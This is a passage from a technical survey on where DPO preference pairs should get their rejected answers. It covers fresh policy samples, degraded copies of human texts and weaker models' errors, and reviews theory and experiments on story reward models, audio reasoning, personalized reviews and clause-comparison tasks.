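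HyPO would be easy to combine with degraded texts because it needs no new rejected answers or labels. But its penalty only keeps the policy close to the reference model. If the reference model already invents trials in 5% of its answers, the penalty does not train the policy to stop.

### What training can generalise to

Pan and colleagues proved that DPO leaves the probability of a good answer unchanged if that answer never appears in the data. This can't hold exactly for a language model, because its answers share parameters and their probabilities add up to one. Training on some answers therefore always affects others, and the direction of that effect is what matters.

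Song and colleagues tested this with a simulation of 100 possible answers, each described by 16 numerical features that determined its reward. They trained on 10,000 pairs drawn from only 50 of the answers, which did not include the best one. DPO still raised the best answer's probability, while the average probability of the preferred answers in the data fell. The policy had learned which features lead to a high reward, so it also favored the best answer, which had more of them.

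In another simulation, the answers shared no features, so learning about one gave no information about the others. DPO raised the average probability of the answers missing from the data, even though those answers could be arbitrarily bad.

Language models share features across answers, though nobody has a list of them. Training on pairs about buried answers and pairs about doses may teach the policy to avoid both mistakes in the same answer, even if no example does. These pairs would reduce invented trials only if the model represents that mistake similarly to one of the other two, which is hard to know in advance.

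### When fresh samples help

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, asked when it helps to keep sampling from the policy. They used artificial tasks in which the reward depended only on an answer's length. In one task, the shortest answers were best, but the reference model seldom wrote very short ones. In another, the best answers were those closest to the average length in the existing data, and the reference model already wrote such answers often.

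Methods that sampled more often from the current policy learned faster and reached better results when the best answers were rare, but sampling frequency made little difference when those answers were already common. DPO on fresh pairs ranked by a reward model did best when short answers were rewarded, and all the methods performed similarly when answers of average length were rewarded.

The reward model was trained on the same preference data that the offline methods used. Fresh sampling therefore helped without new human judgements, because the reward model applied what it had learned from the existing ones to the policy's current answers.

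Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, explain why the benefit can build up. If the first batch of pairs is large enough to improve the policy, the improved policy writes more answers like those of the ideal one, so the next batch is more informative. They prove that reducing the error to $\varepsilon$ takes a number of pairs proportional to

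$$C \ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon} \;\text{ with fresh samples, and }\; \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2} \;\text{ in the worst case with fixed ones}$$

Here $C$ measures how poorly the starting policy covers the differences between answers that determine the reward. For an error of 0.01, the factors multiplying $C$ are 4.6 and 10,000. The real gap is likely far smaller, because the proof assumes a simple kind of policy and labels that follow the true preferences, and it compares fresh sampling with the hardest cases for fixed data.

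### Why random samples from the policy add little

A developer with good human-written answers might simply pair each one with whatever the policy currently writes. Pan and colleagues proved that this is almost the same as supervised fine-tuning on the human answers. If the chosen answers come from a fixed distribution $\pi_w$ and the rejected ones are fresh, unselected samples from the policy, then for small $\beta$ the gradient of the DPO loss is approximately

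$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\Big(-\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_w}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big]\Big)$$

The first term is the ordinary imitation loss, and the second is a mild penalty for moving away from the reference model.

The rejected answers nearly drop out because of how probabilities add up. Early in training, every pair has a weight of about one half, so the push against the rejected answers is proportional to

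$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = 0$$

The rejected answers include the policy's good and bad answers exactly as often as the policy writes them, so training against all of them equally has no net effect. The penalty term comes only from the small differences in weight between pairs.

Pan and colleagues tested the prediction on the prompts of two datasets, starting from the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model after its supervised fine-tuning. On UltraFeedback, the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score was 35.8 with further fine-tuning and 37.6 with DPO that used fresh samples as the rejected answers. On Open Assistant 2, the scores were 18.7 with fine-tuning and 19.0 with DPO. DPO was slightly ahead on nine of the ten scores across five benchmarks, so the rejected answers may have contributed a little.

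The cancellation happens only if the developer doesn't select the samples. If the developer keeps only the 300 answers that bury their point and uses those as rejected answers, training pushes the model away from burying the point, and that push doesn't cancel. Most on-policy recipes select their rejected answers, for example by taking the lowest-scoring of several, so the theorem doesn't make those answers irrelevant.

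Another of Pan and colleagues' results suggests that how the rejected answers are selected matters. When they paired the same chosen answers with the worst of five fixed answers instead, the model did better than the one trained against fresh samples on eight of the ten scores. On *UltraFeedback*, for instance, it scored 62.2 on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, while the other model scored 58.0. They did not design the experiments for this comparison, but the result is a reason not to assume that on-policy answers are always better rejected answers.

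### How much the chosen answers matter

In these experiments, changing the quality of the chosen answer affected the results more than changing the quality of the rejected one. When the gap in quality between the two answers is wider, the chosen answer is often better, so Pan and colleagues also tried to separate the two effects. The table shows the difference in AlpacaEval 2 score between pairs of *UltraFeedback* datasets.

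| What differed between the datasets | Gain in score |
|---|---|
| Better chosen answers, with about the same gap | 7.1 to 8.7 |
| Wider gap, with chosen answers of roughly similar quality | 3.0 to 4.6 |
| Wider gap, with identical chosen answers | 0.8 to 1.4 |

The datasets differed by unequal amounts, so the gains are easier to compare when each is divided by the change in the reward model's score. Raising the chosen answers' score by one point added 2.3 to 4.0 points on AlpacaEval 2, while lowering the rejected answers' score by one point added only 0.3 to 0.9.

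Replacing some of the existing data with answers from the policy raised the AlpacaEval 2 score more when the chosen answers were good. With good chosen answers, the score rose from 34.5 to 39.4 with a 10% share of on-policy data and to 39.2 with a 20% share. With poor chosen answers, the same shares raised it from 25.8 to only 27.7 and 27.4. Even with good chosen answers, the TruthfulQA score fell by about two points.

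These results favor spending money on good human texts over making the rejected answers as bad as possible. They don't show that human texts are better than the alternatives, because quality in these experiments means a reward model's score, which doesn't measure whether the policy could plausibly have written the answer. Geng and colleagues' work on delta learning also suggests that improving the chosen answers stops helping once they are about as good as the policy's own.

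What the policy learns from a human-written text depends on the rejected answer paired with it. If the rejected answer is a random sample from the policy, the policy mostly learns to imitate the text, including its human phrasing. This may partly explain the problems with the human refusals used for Index SLM.

When the rejected answer is a degraded copy of the chosen one, much of the effect of their shared wording cancels out, so the pair mainly teaches the policy to avoid the flaw. The theorem doesn't apply here, because the rejected answer is neither a sample from the policy nor independent of the chosen one. Degraded copies can therefore teach something that fine-tuning on the human texts would not, but they may transfer less of what makes those texts good.

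### An ideal mixture of rejected answers

If both random samples and extreme failures are poor choices, one can ask which rejected answers would be ideal. Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, derived a formula for them. They assume that the chosen answers are distributed like the reference model's own, which is roughly true if developers have already fine-tuned the model on them. For DPO to arrive at a target policy $\pi^*$, the rejected answers should then follow

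$$\pi_l(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}$$

The rejected answers should look like the reference model's usual output, but with more of the answers that the target policy would write less often than the reference model does. Solving Pan and colleagues' ratio formula for the rejected distribution gives the same formula, which therefore requires the two answers in a pair to be independent.

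Suppose the reference model buries the answer 30% of the time and the developer wants to reduce this to 10%. With $\beta = 1$, about 62% of the rejected answers should have this mistake. With $\beta = 0.1$, the share should be only 33%, slightly higher than among the chosen answers, because DPO then raises the ratio between the chosen and rejected distributions to the tenth power.

When the chosen answers come from another source, the same algebra replaces the first $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the formula with their distribution. If they are human texts, the ideal rejected answers would resemble them but contain more of the policy's characteristic mistakes. This is close to the aim of degradation, provided that the principles name the right mistakes. However, a degraded dataset goes further than the formula's ideal. Each mistake is in every rejected answer for its principle and in none of the chosen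 ones, so the loss keeps pushing the mistake's probability towards zero.

Won and colleagues tested the theory on artificial distributions, where they knew the target and could use the formula to sample rejected answers. DPO came closer to the target than four alternative losses. Their experiments with language models used existing datasets and tested other parts of the theory. Applying the formula directly would require knowing the target policy's probabilities, and a developer who already knew them would have little need for preference training.

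### Randomly chosen wrong answers in medicine

Tanna and Jindal (2026), in *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal*, took their rejected answers from MedQA, a collection of four-option medical exam questions. They used the text of the correct option as the chosen answer and a random wrong option as the rejected one. The models had to answer in their own words without seeing the options. The table gives the share of 500 test questions that each model answered correctly by the study's exact-match measure.

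| Model | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, 3.8B | 56.0% | 68.0% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.5% | 77.5% | 63.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.5% | 57.0% | 64.0% |

DPO improved all three models, but it did worse than fine-tuning on two of them and better on the third, Llama-3.2-3B. Tanna and Jindal attribute this to how easily a model with strong medical knowledge can rule out a random wrong option. If the right drug is heparin, rejecting another anticoagulant, such as warfarin, takes knowledge that rejecting an unrelated drug does not. Llama-3.2-3B had the least medical knowledge at the start, so it could learn even from arbitrary wrong options. Consistent with this explanation, the training loss of the other two models dropped almost to zero around step 400, although it later rose.

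The evidence is limited because each DPO result comes from a single run and nobody trained the same models on near misses for comparison. DPO scored slightly or clearly below fine-tuning on all three models on Token-F1, the study's preferred measure, which is based on word overlap with the correct answer. Llama, for example, scored 0.113 with DPO and 0.124 with fine-tuning.

The two measures also don't fit their descriptions. An answer that matches the correct text word for word would score 1 on both, so the average Token-F1 could not be lower than the exact-match rate. Exact match probably counts any answer that contains the correct phrase. If so, DPO made Llama give the right answer more often, but with more words around it.

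Fine-tuning may also have had an advantage unrelated to the rejected answers. It directly trains a model to write the short reference phrase, while DPO only trains it to make that phrase more probable relative to the wrong one.

### Why difficulty depends on the model

A rejected answer that is useful for training one model can waste computation on another that would rarely produce it. If a model gives a mistake a probability of 0.3, reducing that tenfold frees 0.27 for other answers. If the initial probability is 0.001, the same reduction frees 0.0009. Both changes add 2.3 to the margin, so they have the same effect on the loss.

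Published pairs can therefore work well for the model they were built for and poorly for a stronger one. A developer can check this by measuring how probable the rejected answers are under the policy. For long texts, it is more informative to measure the probability per token than the total, and to measure it over the altered passage rather than the whole answer. A low probability doesn't rule out a mistake, because the policy can make the same mistake in different words.

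### Keeping the pairs up to date

A policy changes during training, so the rejected answers it can learn from change too. Suppose that after one round the health model buries its answer only 3% of the time, but now begins 20% of its answers with needless warnings. A fixed dataset still has hundreds of pairs about buried answers and may have none about warnings. The policy no longer learns much from the old pairs, though they do little harm because their weight shrinks as their margins grow.

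*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes the most thorough remedy, online DPO, which makes new pairs at every step from the best and worst of the current policy's answers. In the health example, 1,000 new answers would include about 200 with needless warnings.

Sampling new answers from the updated model less often saves computation but slows learning. Tajwar and colleagues updated a model on 64 answers at a time and varied how many answers they sampled before switching to the updated model. When short answers were best, the model learned more slowly with 192 or 256 answers per round than with 64 or 128, because the later updates in each round used answers from an outdated version of the model.

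PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits the influence of outdated samples, worked about as well with eight updates per sample as with one. A method that imitates the best of several samples worked better with two updates per sample than with one, but many more hurt performance. The PPO result may not carry over to ordinary DPO, which has no protection against outdated samples.

Fresh sampling has two weaknesses that degradation can offset. Mistakes the model rarely makes will rarely appear in the samples, and the answer a reward model scores lowest isn't necessarily the one with an error such as a wrong dose. Kim and colleagues also note that repeated training on one AI judge's labels can lead to overfitting or degenerate output.

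A developer could combine the methods by balancing the pairs across principles in each round. A judge would check a sample of the policy's current answers against every principle, and the developer would decide how many pairs each principle needs based on how often the answers violate it and how harmful those violations are. The policy's own answers could supply the common mistakes, and degraded texts could supply the rare ones. This scheme is based on the counts above, not on an experiment.

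Kim and colleagues offer some theoretical support for choosing pairs deliberately. They designed a sampler that selects answers in advance so that the comparisons cover every relevant feature, and proved that DPO then converges in two rounds, no matter how poor the starting policy's coverage was. Using the sampler requires knowing the relevant features, just as building a balanced dataset requires a complete list of principles.

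Balancing the mistakes on the list doesn't add any that are missing from it. To find the invented trials, someone has to read the policy's answers without a checklist. If a mistake occurs in 5% of answers, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including it at least once. Rarer mistakes need larger samples, and the reader still has to recognize the mistake, which for an invented trial means looking up the citation.

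## Experiments that compare the sources, and recipes that mix them

An ideal comparison would pair the same human-written answers with degraded copies in one dataset and with losing model answers in another. It would then train the same policy on each dataset with DPO and ask people which resulting policy writes better. The closest experiments either start from human texts but train a reward model instead of a policy, or train a policy but lack either human texts or degraded copies.

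### Human stories and their rewrites

The closest test comes from Xia and colleagues, who trained reward models for fiction partly on about 30,000 human stories paired with model rewrites. They say the rewrites change characters' motives or key plot points, break the chain of cause and effect, or simplify the language. Each prompt limited the change, for instance to the ending, so that trivial differences would not reveal which story was the rewrite.

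Xia and colleagues had first tried using human stories without rewriting them. The human story was the chosen answer, and a story a model wrote separately was the rejected one. The resulting reward model picked the best of four stories less than 30% of the time, while guessing would be right 25% of the time. Training also converged quickly, and they suspect the reward model had learned surface features of human writing instead of quality.

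However, a reward model that could only recognise human writing would score higher than this, at about 59%. In 509 of the benchmark's 1,133 questions, the right answer is a human story presented with three model-written ones. Such a model would get all 509 right and, by guessing, a quarter of the rest. The shortcut was probably something narrower, such as the formatting of the training stories, that didn't carry over to the test.

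To replace these pairs, they devised a method called human-guided continuation. Two models receive the same premise, but only one receives the human author's continuation as well. Its story becomes the chosen answer, and the other model's story becomes the rejected one. Models write both stories, so the two no longer differ in whether a human or a model wrote them, but the pairs used to train the policy or reward model don't include the human wording. The stories may also differ greatly. In the example prompts, one model retells and extends the opening of a human story, while the other invents a story from the title alone. This method supplied about 10,000 pairs.

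Another 6,000 pairs have human stories on both sides. For each pair, Xia and colleagues took two similar stories from Douban, a Chinese website, and marked the one with more readers as chosen. GPT-4o then wrote a premise that could have led to either.

### Replacing the rewrites

To find out what each kind of pair contributed, Xia and colleagues replaced one kind at a time with the same number of pairs in which a larger model's story was always chosen over a smaller model's. They then retrained the reward model from Qwen3-8B. Replacing the rewrites lowered its reported accuracy from 75.0% to 69.9%.

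The reported averages don't match the scores for the five categories of question. The last row of this table weights each category by its number of questions:

| Category (questions) | All pairs | Rewrites replaced | Guided continuations replaced | Human-human pairs replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence (265) | 77.5 | 73.4 | 81.5 | 82.3 |
| Creativity (292) | 78.8 | 68.1 | 70.4 | 70.4 |
| Characterization (215) | 71.6 | 71.3 | 76.2 | 78.6 |
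| Fluency (225) | 74.2 | 65.2 | 67.1 | 68.9 |
| Relevance (136) | 69.1 | 68.7 | 72.8 | 75.0 |
| Reported average | 75.0 | 69.9 | 72.8 | 73.9 |
| Recalculated average | 75.1 | 69.4 | 73.7 | 75.0 |

The main result holds after the correction, because replacing the rewrites still lowers the score, now by 5.6 points. With 1,133 questions, that drop is about three standard errors, so chance in the choice of questions is unlikely to explain it. Chance variation in training is harder to rule out, because the comparison appears to use one run per dataset. The correction does, however, eliminate the apparent benefit of the human-human pairs.

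The category scores make the result harder to interpret. When Xia and colleagues removed the rewrites, the characterization score hardly changed, even though rewrites that change motives should teach a reward model about characterization. Most of the loss was in creativity and fluency, and those two scores also fell when they replaced either of the other kinds of pair. Some of the loss may therefore come from adding more stories by the larger and smaller models rather than from removing the rewrites.

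Xia and colleagues also replaced three times as many rewrites as guided continuations. Per 10,000 pairs, the loss was about 1.9 points for the rewrites and 1.3 for the continuations, a much smaller difference than the totals suggest.

The replacement changed both answers in each pair. The chosen answer was a human story in the original pairs and a model's story in the replacements. The experiment therefore compares two complete ways of building pairs, and the original pairs' advantage could come from the human stories as much as from the rewrites.

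### How much the story result supports degradation

Xia and colleagues' prompts don't quite match their description of the rewrites. They don't ask for a flaw in any of their ten example prompts. In two, they ask for a different emotional tone or a different final scene. In the other eight, they ask for what sound like improvements, such as consistent motives, more poetic language or richer inner conflict. If these examples are typical, many of the rejected stories are a model's attempts to improve human stories, and the "rejected" label is correct only if those attempts failed.

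The researchers justified the labels by assuming that human stories are generally better, and checked the assumption on 20 samples. Other evidence shows that it can fail. In *LLUMI* (2026), which studied replies to people seeking mental health support online, raters scored a DPO-trained model's replies above community members' original replies on every measure, by 22% for readability and 49% for empathy. Like most people who post stories online, those community members are not professional writers.

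Part of the benchmark rests on the same assumption as the training data, that the human-written story is best. For the 509 questions with a human story, Xia and colleagues presumed that it was the best of the four, asked annotators only to confirm this, and dropped 91 cases in which the annotators were unsure. A reward model trained on human stories as chosen answers has an advantage on these questions. If the whole 5.6-point loss came from them, the loss would be about 12.5 points on these questions and zero on those with only model-written stories. The researchers don't report the ablation results separately for the two groups.

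The reward model does seem to have used one shortcut, treating uneven sentence lengths as evidence of quality. Human writers mix very short and very long sentences more than models do, a difference that shows up in the kurtosis of their sentence lengths. The stories the reward model picked had a kurtosis 11.8% higher than the stories marked as best in the benchmark, and the figure was 12.8% for the stories it picked wrongly.

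Still, the full reward model learned something that applies to model-written fiction. Llama-3.1-70B wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 premises, and people ranked them. The reward model's top picks ranked below another reward model's in fewer than 30% of cases. The full model was trained on all the kinds of pair, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of the rewrites. Nobody trained a story-writing policy on the rewrites, so the experiment couldn't show whether they cause likelihood displacement.

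### Invented errors against the model's own

*Long Listening Thoughts* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled comparison, using a policy trained by DPO. The model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, answers questions about audio clips and explains its reasoning. The researchers tried two sources of wrong reasoning to serve as rejected answers.

For the first source, a larger text-only model received a question, the correct reasoning and a detailed written description of the clip. It rewrote the reasoning to include a misheard or misinterpreted detail and reach a wrong answer, while keeping the length and format. This is degradation, although the starting text was not written by humans. The correct reasoning came from AF-Think, an existing collection of model-written explanations, and models also wrote the longer versions of these explanations.

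For the second source, the researchers had Qwen2.5-Omni-7B itself answer the questions and kept the responses with wrong answers. They expected this to work less well, because one model's errors vary little and may not suit another model.

They used each wrong explanation in up to three kinds of pair. The chosen answer could be the short correct explanation, a longer correct one that includes a check of the reasoning, or the wrong explanation followed by a correction. In one response, for example, the trained model first identifies the noise of an amusement-park ride as splashing water and answers "log flume", then identifies metallic clanking and corrects its answer to "roller coaster".

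Before DPO, the researchers fine-tuned the model on about 1.16 million correct explanations. The table gives its accuracy on three sets of audio questions:

| Training | MMAU Test-mini | MMAR | MMSU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 76.3 | 62.2 | 65.0 |
| DPO with invented errors | 78.2 | 63.7 | 66.0 |
| DPO with the model's own errors | 77.9 | 63.7 | 65.8 |

DPO helped with either source, and results from the two sources differed by at most 0.3 points. Accuracy depended more on what the researchers paired with the errors. When they left out the pairs with a corrected error and used more of the other two kinds, accuracy fell by 1.5 points on MMAR and 1.6 on MMSU, but rose by 0.1 on MMAU.

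In a smaller experiment, they trained the model by imitation alone on explanations for 50,000 questions, including wrong explanations followed by corrections. The model scored 74.6 on MMAU and 60.2 on MMAR when the errors were invented, and 72.9 and 58.3 when they were its own. On MMSU, it scored higher with its own errors, at 64.4 against 63.3. Imitation also trains the model to reproduce the error before the correction, so these results are only weak evidence about rejected answers.

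### Why the two kinds of error came out level

The sources differed most clearly in quantity. From 50,000 questions, one round of sampling from the audio model produced 4,100 usable explanations with an error and a correction, while having the larger model invent errors produced 31,400. A second round added 4,300, but 1,800 of those were for questions the first round already covered. Developers who depend on a model's own errors may therefore run short of them, especially when the model is usually right.

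Kim, Yang and colleagues also measured how probable each kind of text was under the model. They report average log-probabilities per token, which convert to these typical probabilities:

| Text | Original model | After fine-tuning, before DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Short correct explanation | 11% | 49% |
| Invented error | 8% | 14% |
| The model's own error | 46% | 20% |

The original model was so unlikely to write the invented errors that they looked like a poor choice for training. Fine-tuning on correct explanations made them more probable, presumably because they have the same format and length as those explanations. It also made the model's own errors less probable, since it moved the model away from its earlier way of explaining things. By the time DPO began, most of the gap in probability between the two kinds of errors had closed.

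This is encouraging for degradation. If developers first fine-tune the policy on the chosen texts, degraded copies of those texts may be closer to what it would write than they seemed before fine-tuning. However, a higher probability per token could reflect only the shared format, and the policy might still never make the particular mistake in the degraded copy.

The experiment also didn't test fresh on-policy errors, because the audio model's own errors came from the version before fine-tuning and were out of date when DPO started. Tajwar and colleagues' results on fresh sampling suggest that samples from the fine-tuned model might have done better than either source.

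The researchers found that the fine-tuned model also separated correct explanations more clearly from the invented errors than from its own errors. They don't claim this explains the results, and it probably doesn't explain much, because a gap already present in the reference model adds nothing to the margin.

### Real reviews and model-written ones

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, trained Llama-2-7B to write a book review as a particular Amazon customer would. The chosen answer was the customer's real review. The rejected answer was either another customer's real review or one that a language model had written from scratch.

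After ordinary DPO, the trained policy's reviews matched the customer's own more closely when the rejected answers were other customers' reviews than when they were model-written. ROUGE-1, which measures how many words two texts share on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.360 with other customers' reviews and 0.332 with model-written ones. Two other measures of overlap gave the same order. A plausible reason is that when the rejected answer was a real review, people had written both answers, so the policy could not lower its loss just by preferring human writing and had to learn what set this customer apart.

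The advantage of real reviews depended on how the researchers chose the pairs. CoPE and DICE, two earlier methods, choose answers by how much training has changed their probability. The researchers' own methods, UG and EG-UG, favor pairs in which one answer is much more similar to the customer's real review than the other. METEOR measures word overlap and counts synonyms and different forms of a word as matches.

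| Method | ROUGE-1, real reviews rejected | ROUGE-1, model reviews rejected | METEOR, real reviews rejected | METEOR, model reviews rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.360 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.314 |
| CoPE | 0.333 | 0.341 | 0.273 | 0.311 |
| DICE | 0.302 | 0.339 | 0.245 | 0.242 |
| UG | 0.377 | 0.383 | 0.339 | 0.301 |
| EG-UG | 0.375 | 0.386 | 0.344 | 0.299 |

Real reviews gave higher ROUGE-1 scores than model-written ones only with ordinary DPO, but they gave higher METEOR scores with every method except CoPE. Jin and colleagues conclude that model-written reviews are an adequate substitute for real ones. Their ROUGE-1 scores support this conclusion better than their METEOR scores do.

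The differences may also be within the noise. A baseline called OPPU fine-tunes the model separately for each customer and doesn't use rejected answers. Its ROUGE-1 score on the book reviews is 0.339 in one of the paper's tables and 0.365 in another. This unexplained gap is almost as large as the gap between the two sources of rejected reviews under DPO.

The main experiments raise a more basic doubt about human-written chosen answers. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on the human texts, then applied DPO with the same texts as chosen answers and model-written texts as rejected ones. DPO raised ROUGE-1 from 0.308 to 0.332 on book reviews but lowered it on the other three tasks, from 0.367 to 0.249 for academic abstracts, from 0.441 to 0.327 for product reviews and from 0.224 to 0.164 for news headlines.

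UG avoided this and beat fine-tuning on all four tasks. It takes both answers from ten samples from the fine-tuned model and uses the human text only to rank them. This resembles the finding with Index SLM, where a model's own refusals were safer chosen answers than human-written ones. Part of UG's lead is less meaningful, though, because the researchers used ROUGE both to choose its pairs and to test it. ROUGE is also a crude measure of whether a review sounds like its author, because it measures word overlap.

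### The comparisons side by side

The table adds two results from earlier sections, which compared RLCD and CLAIR with judge-labelled pairs.

| Study and task | Chosen answers | Rejected answers | Model trained | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues, stories | Human stories, or a larger model's stories | Rewrites of the human stories, or a smaller model's stories | Reward model | Rewrites ahead, 75.1% to 69.4% after recalculation |
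| Xia and colleagues, stories | Human stories | Stories that a model wrote separately | Reward model | Under 30%, close to guessing |
| Kim, Yang and colleagues, audio questions | Model-written explanations | Invented errors, or the model's own errors | Policy, with DPO | Within 0.3 points on three benchmarks |
| Kim, Yang and colleagues, audio questions | Not applicable | The same two kinds of error, each followed by a correction | Policy, by imitation | Invented errors ahead on two benchmarks, behind on one |
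| Jin and colleagues, book reviews | The customer's real review | Other customers' reviews, or model-written reviews | Policy, with DPO | Real reviews ahead, 0.360 to 0.332 |
| Jin and colleagues, book reviews | Varies by method | The same two sources | Policy, with four other methods of choosing pairs | Model reviews ahead on ROUGE-1, real reviews mostly ahead on METEOR |
| Yang and colleagues (RLCD), helpfulness and harmlessness | Answers to a positive prompt, or a judge's preferred answers | Answers to a negative prompt, or the judge's losing answers | Reward model, then policy | RLCD well ahead with a 7B generator, mixed with a 30B one |
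| D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (CLAIR), general questions | Revised answers, or a judge's preferred answers | The policy's original answers, or the judge's losing answers | Policy | Revisions ahead with APO-zero, judged pairs ahead with DPO |

The experiments found small or inconsistent differences when they changed only the source of the rejected answers, and larger differences when they also changed the chosen answers. We would expect this if Pan and colleagues are right that the chosen answer matters most and that making a sufficiently bad answer worse adds little.

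None of these experiments compares degraded copies of human texts with the policy's own answers as rejected answers in DPO training. The audio study comes closest in method, but its explanations follow a fixed format and have answers that a program can check. Both features, which stories lack, make it easier to write a convincing error and to confirm that it is wrong.

### Using a weaker model's errors first

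Developers can combine the two sources. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (Hossain and Karmaker, 2026) describes a recipe that uses real model errors where possible and artificial ones elsewhere. The policy has to compare two accounts of the same event and list the pairs of clauses that agree, the pairs that conflict, and the clauses that appear in only one account. A set of language models produced the correct ("gold") lists, which agreed closely with a person's on a sample of 100 pairs of accounts.

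The gold list is always the chosen answer. For the rejected answer, Hossain and Karmaker first ask a much weaker model, Llama-3.2-1B, to do the task. They compare its list with the gold one and sort its errors into three types:

- An omission leaves out correct items and adds no wrong ones.
- A false positive adds wrong items.
- A replacement swaps correct items for wrong ones and keeps the list about the same length.

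They discard lists that are correct, empty or very different in length from the gold one. If the gold list has $|G|$ items, an omission or false positive may change the number of items by at most

$$\Delta_{\max} = \max\big(1,\ \text{round}(0.25\,|G|)\big)$$

A typical list of agreeing clauses has eight pairs, so the weaker model's list may have between six and ten. When no suitable list is available, the researchers make one by corrupting the gold list as little as possible with misleading clauses from the same two accounts.

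They also control the proportions of the three types for each task, and give replacements the largest share. If most of the rejected lists had omissions, the policy could lower its loss by writing longer lists, whether or not the extra items were correct. Replacements prevent this because both lists have about the same length. A developer who degrades essays could similarly balance principles that tend to shorten the text with principles that lengthen it.

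However, the length limit doesn't guarantee that the two lists are close, because it restricts only the number of items. A very weak model could return eight pairs of clauses, seven of them wrong, and the list would still qualify as a replacement.

### Results with the mixed recipe

DPO on these pairs worked poorly compared with the alternatives. The table gives scores for Qwen3-8B from 0 to 100, which count both missing and wrong items. The reinforcement learning used a similar score as its reward.

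| Training | Agreeing pairs | Conflicting pairs | Only in first account | Only in second account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, best prompt | 40.7 | 22.7 | 63.7 | 64.5 |
| DPO | 46.3 | 18.6 | 65.8 | 67.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 55.6 | 39.5 | 74.6 | 77.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.0 | 50.8 | 79.3 | 81.5 |

DPO also made two of the other three models worse at finding conflicts. Hossain and Karmaker suggest that the chosen and rejected lists may differ in only a few items, which would give DPO a weak signal. This explanation is consistent with what happened to nearly identical tool calls, but not with the pattern of results here. Lists of conflicts average about two pairs of clauses, so one wrong conflict changes about half the list. Lists of clauses found in only one account average almost 20 items, yet DPO improved the 8-billion-parameter model on those.

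Another possible reason is that the researchers seem to have used DPO instead of fine-tuning, rather than after it. The gold lists would then have been improbable under the policy at the start, and DPO is a poor way to teach a new format. In the audio study, where DPO followed extensive fine-tuning, it added one to two points with either kind of error.

The results don't show whether mixing the sources helped, because Hossain and Karmaker didn't train on the weaker model's errors alone or the corrupted lists alone. The order of preference is still reasonable, because an error that a model made is more likely to resemble the policy's mistakes than one that an editor invented. However, a 1-billion-parameter model's errors may not resemble those of a policy eight times its size. Sampling from the policy itself would address this with little extra work.

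### Other ways to combine the sources

The fallback recipe takes one rejected answer per prompt from the best available source. In the audio study, it would have relied mainly on invented errors, because two rounds of sampling found usable errors of the model's own for only about 6,600 of the 50,000 questions.

A simpler option is to make separate sets of pairs and train on all of them together. Xia and colleagues combined rewrites, guided continuations, human-human pairs and model comparisons this way. Meta's pairs for the Llama 3 image models likewise included answers with inserted errors, and the developers of Olmo 3 combined judged pairs with delta-learning pairs because the two improved different skills. Xia and colleagues' category scores suggest that their sources also affected different skills. The guided continuations seem to have helped with creativity and fluency but lowered the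 scores for coherence and characterization, so a developer who cares most about coherent plots might want fewer of them.

Developers can also use the sources in sequence. Zhou and colleagues trained first on errors that GPT-4V inserted, then on errors the policy itself made when given a noisy image. Starting with degraded texts makes sense when the policy still makes many of the mistakes on the developer's list. The policy's own answers become more useful later, when its remaining mistakes are not on that list.

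Mixing introduces a new risk. If the source of the rejected answer depends on the prompt, so do the features that reveal that source. In a fallback recipe, the artificial errors go to the prompts for which the weaker model gave no suitable answer, and these may be unusually easy or hard. The policy could then learn about real mistakes on one kind of prompt and about the editor's habits on another. To check for this, the developer can record the source with each pair, give a random sample of prompts a rejected answer from each source, and compare the margins after training.
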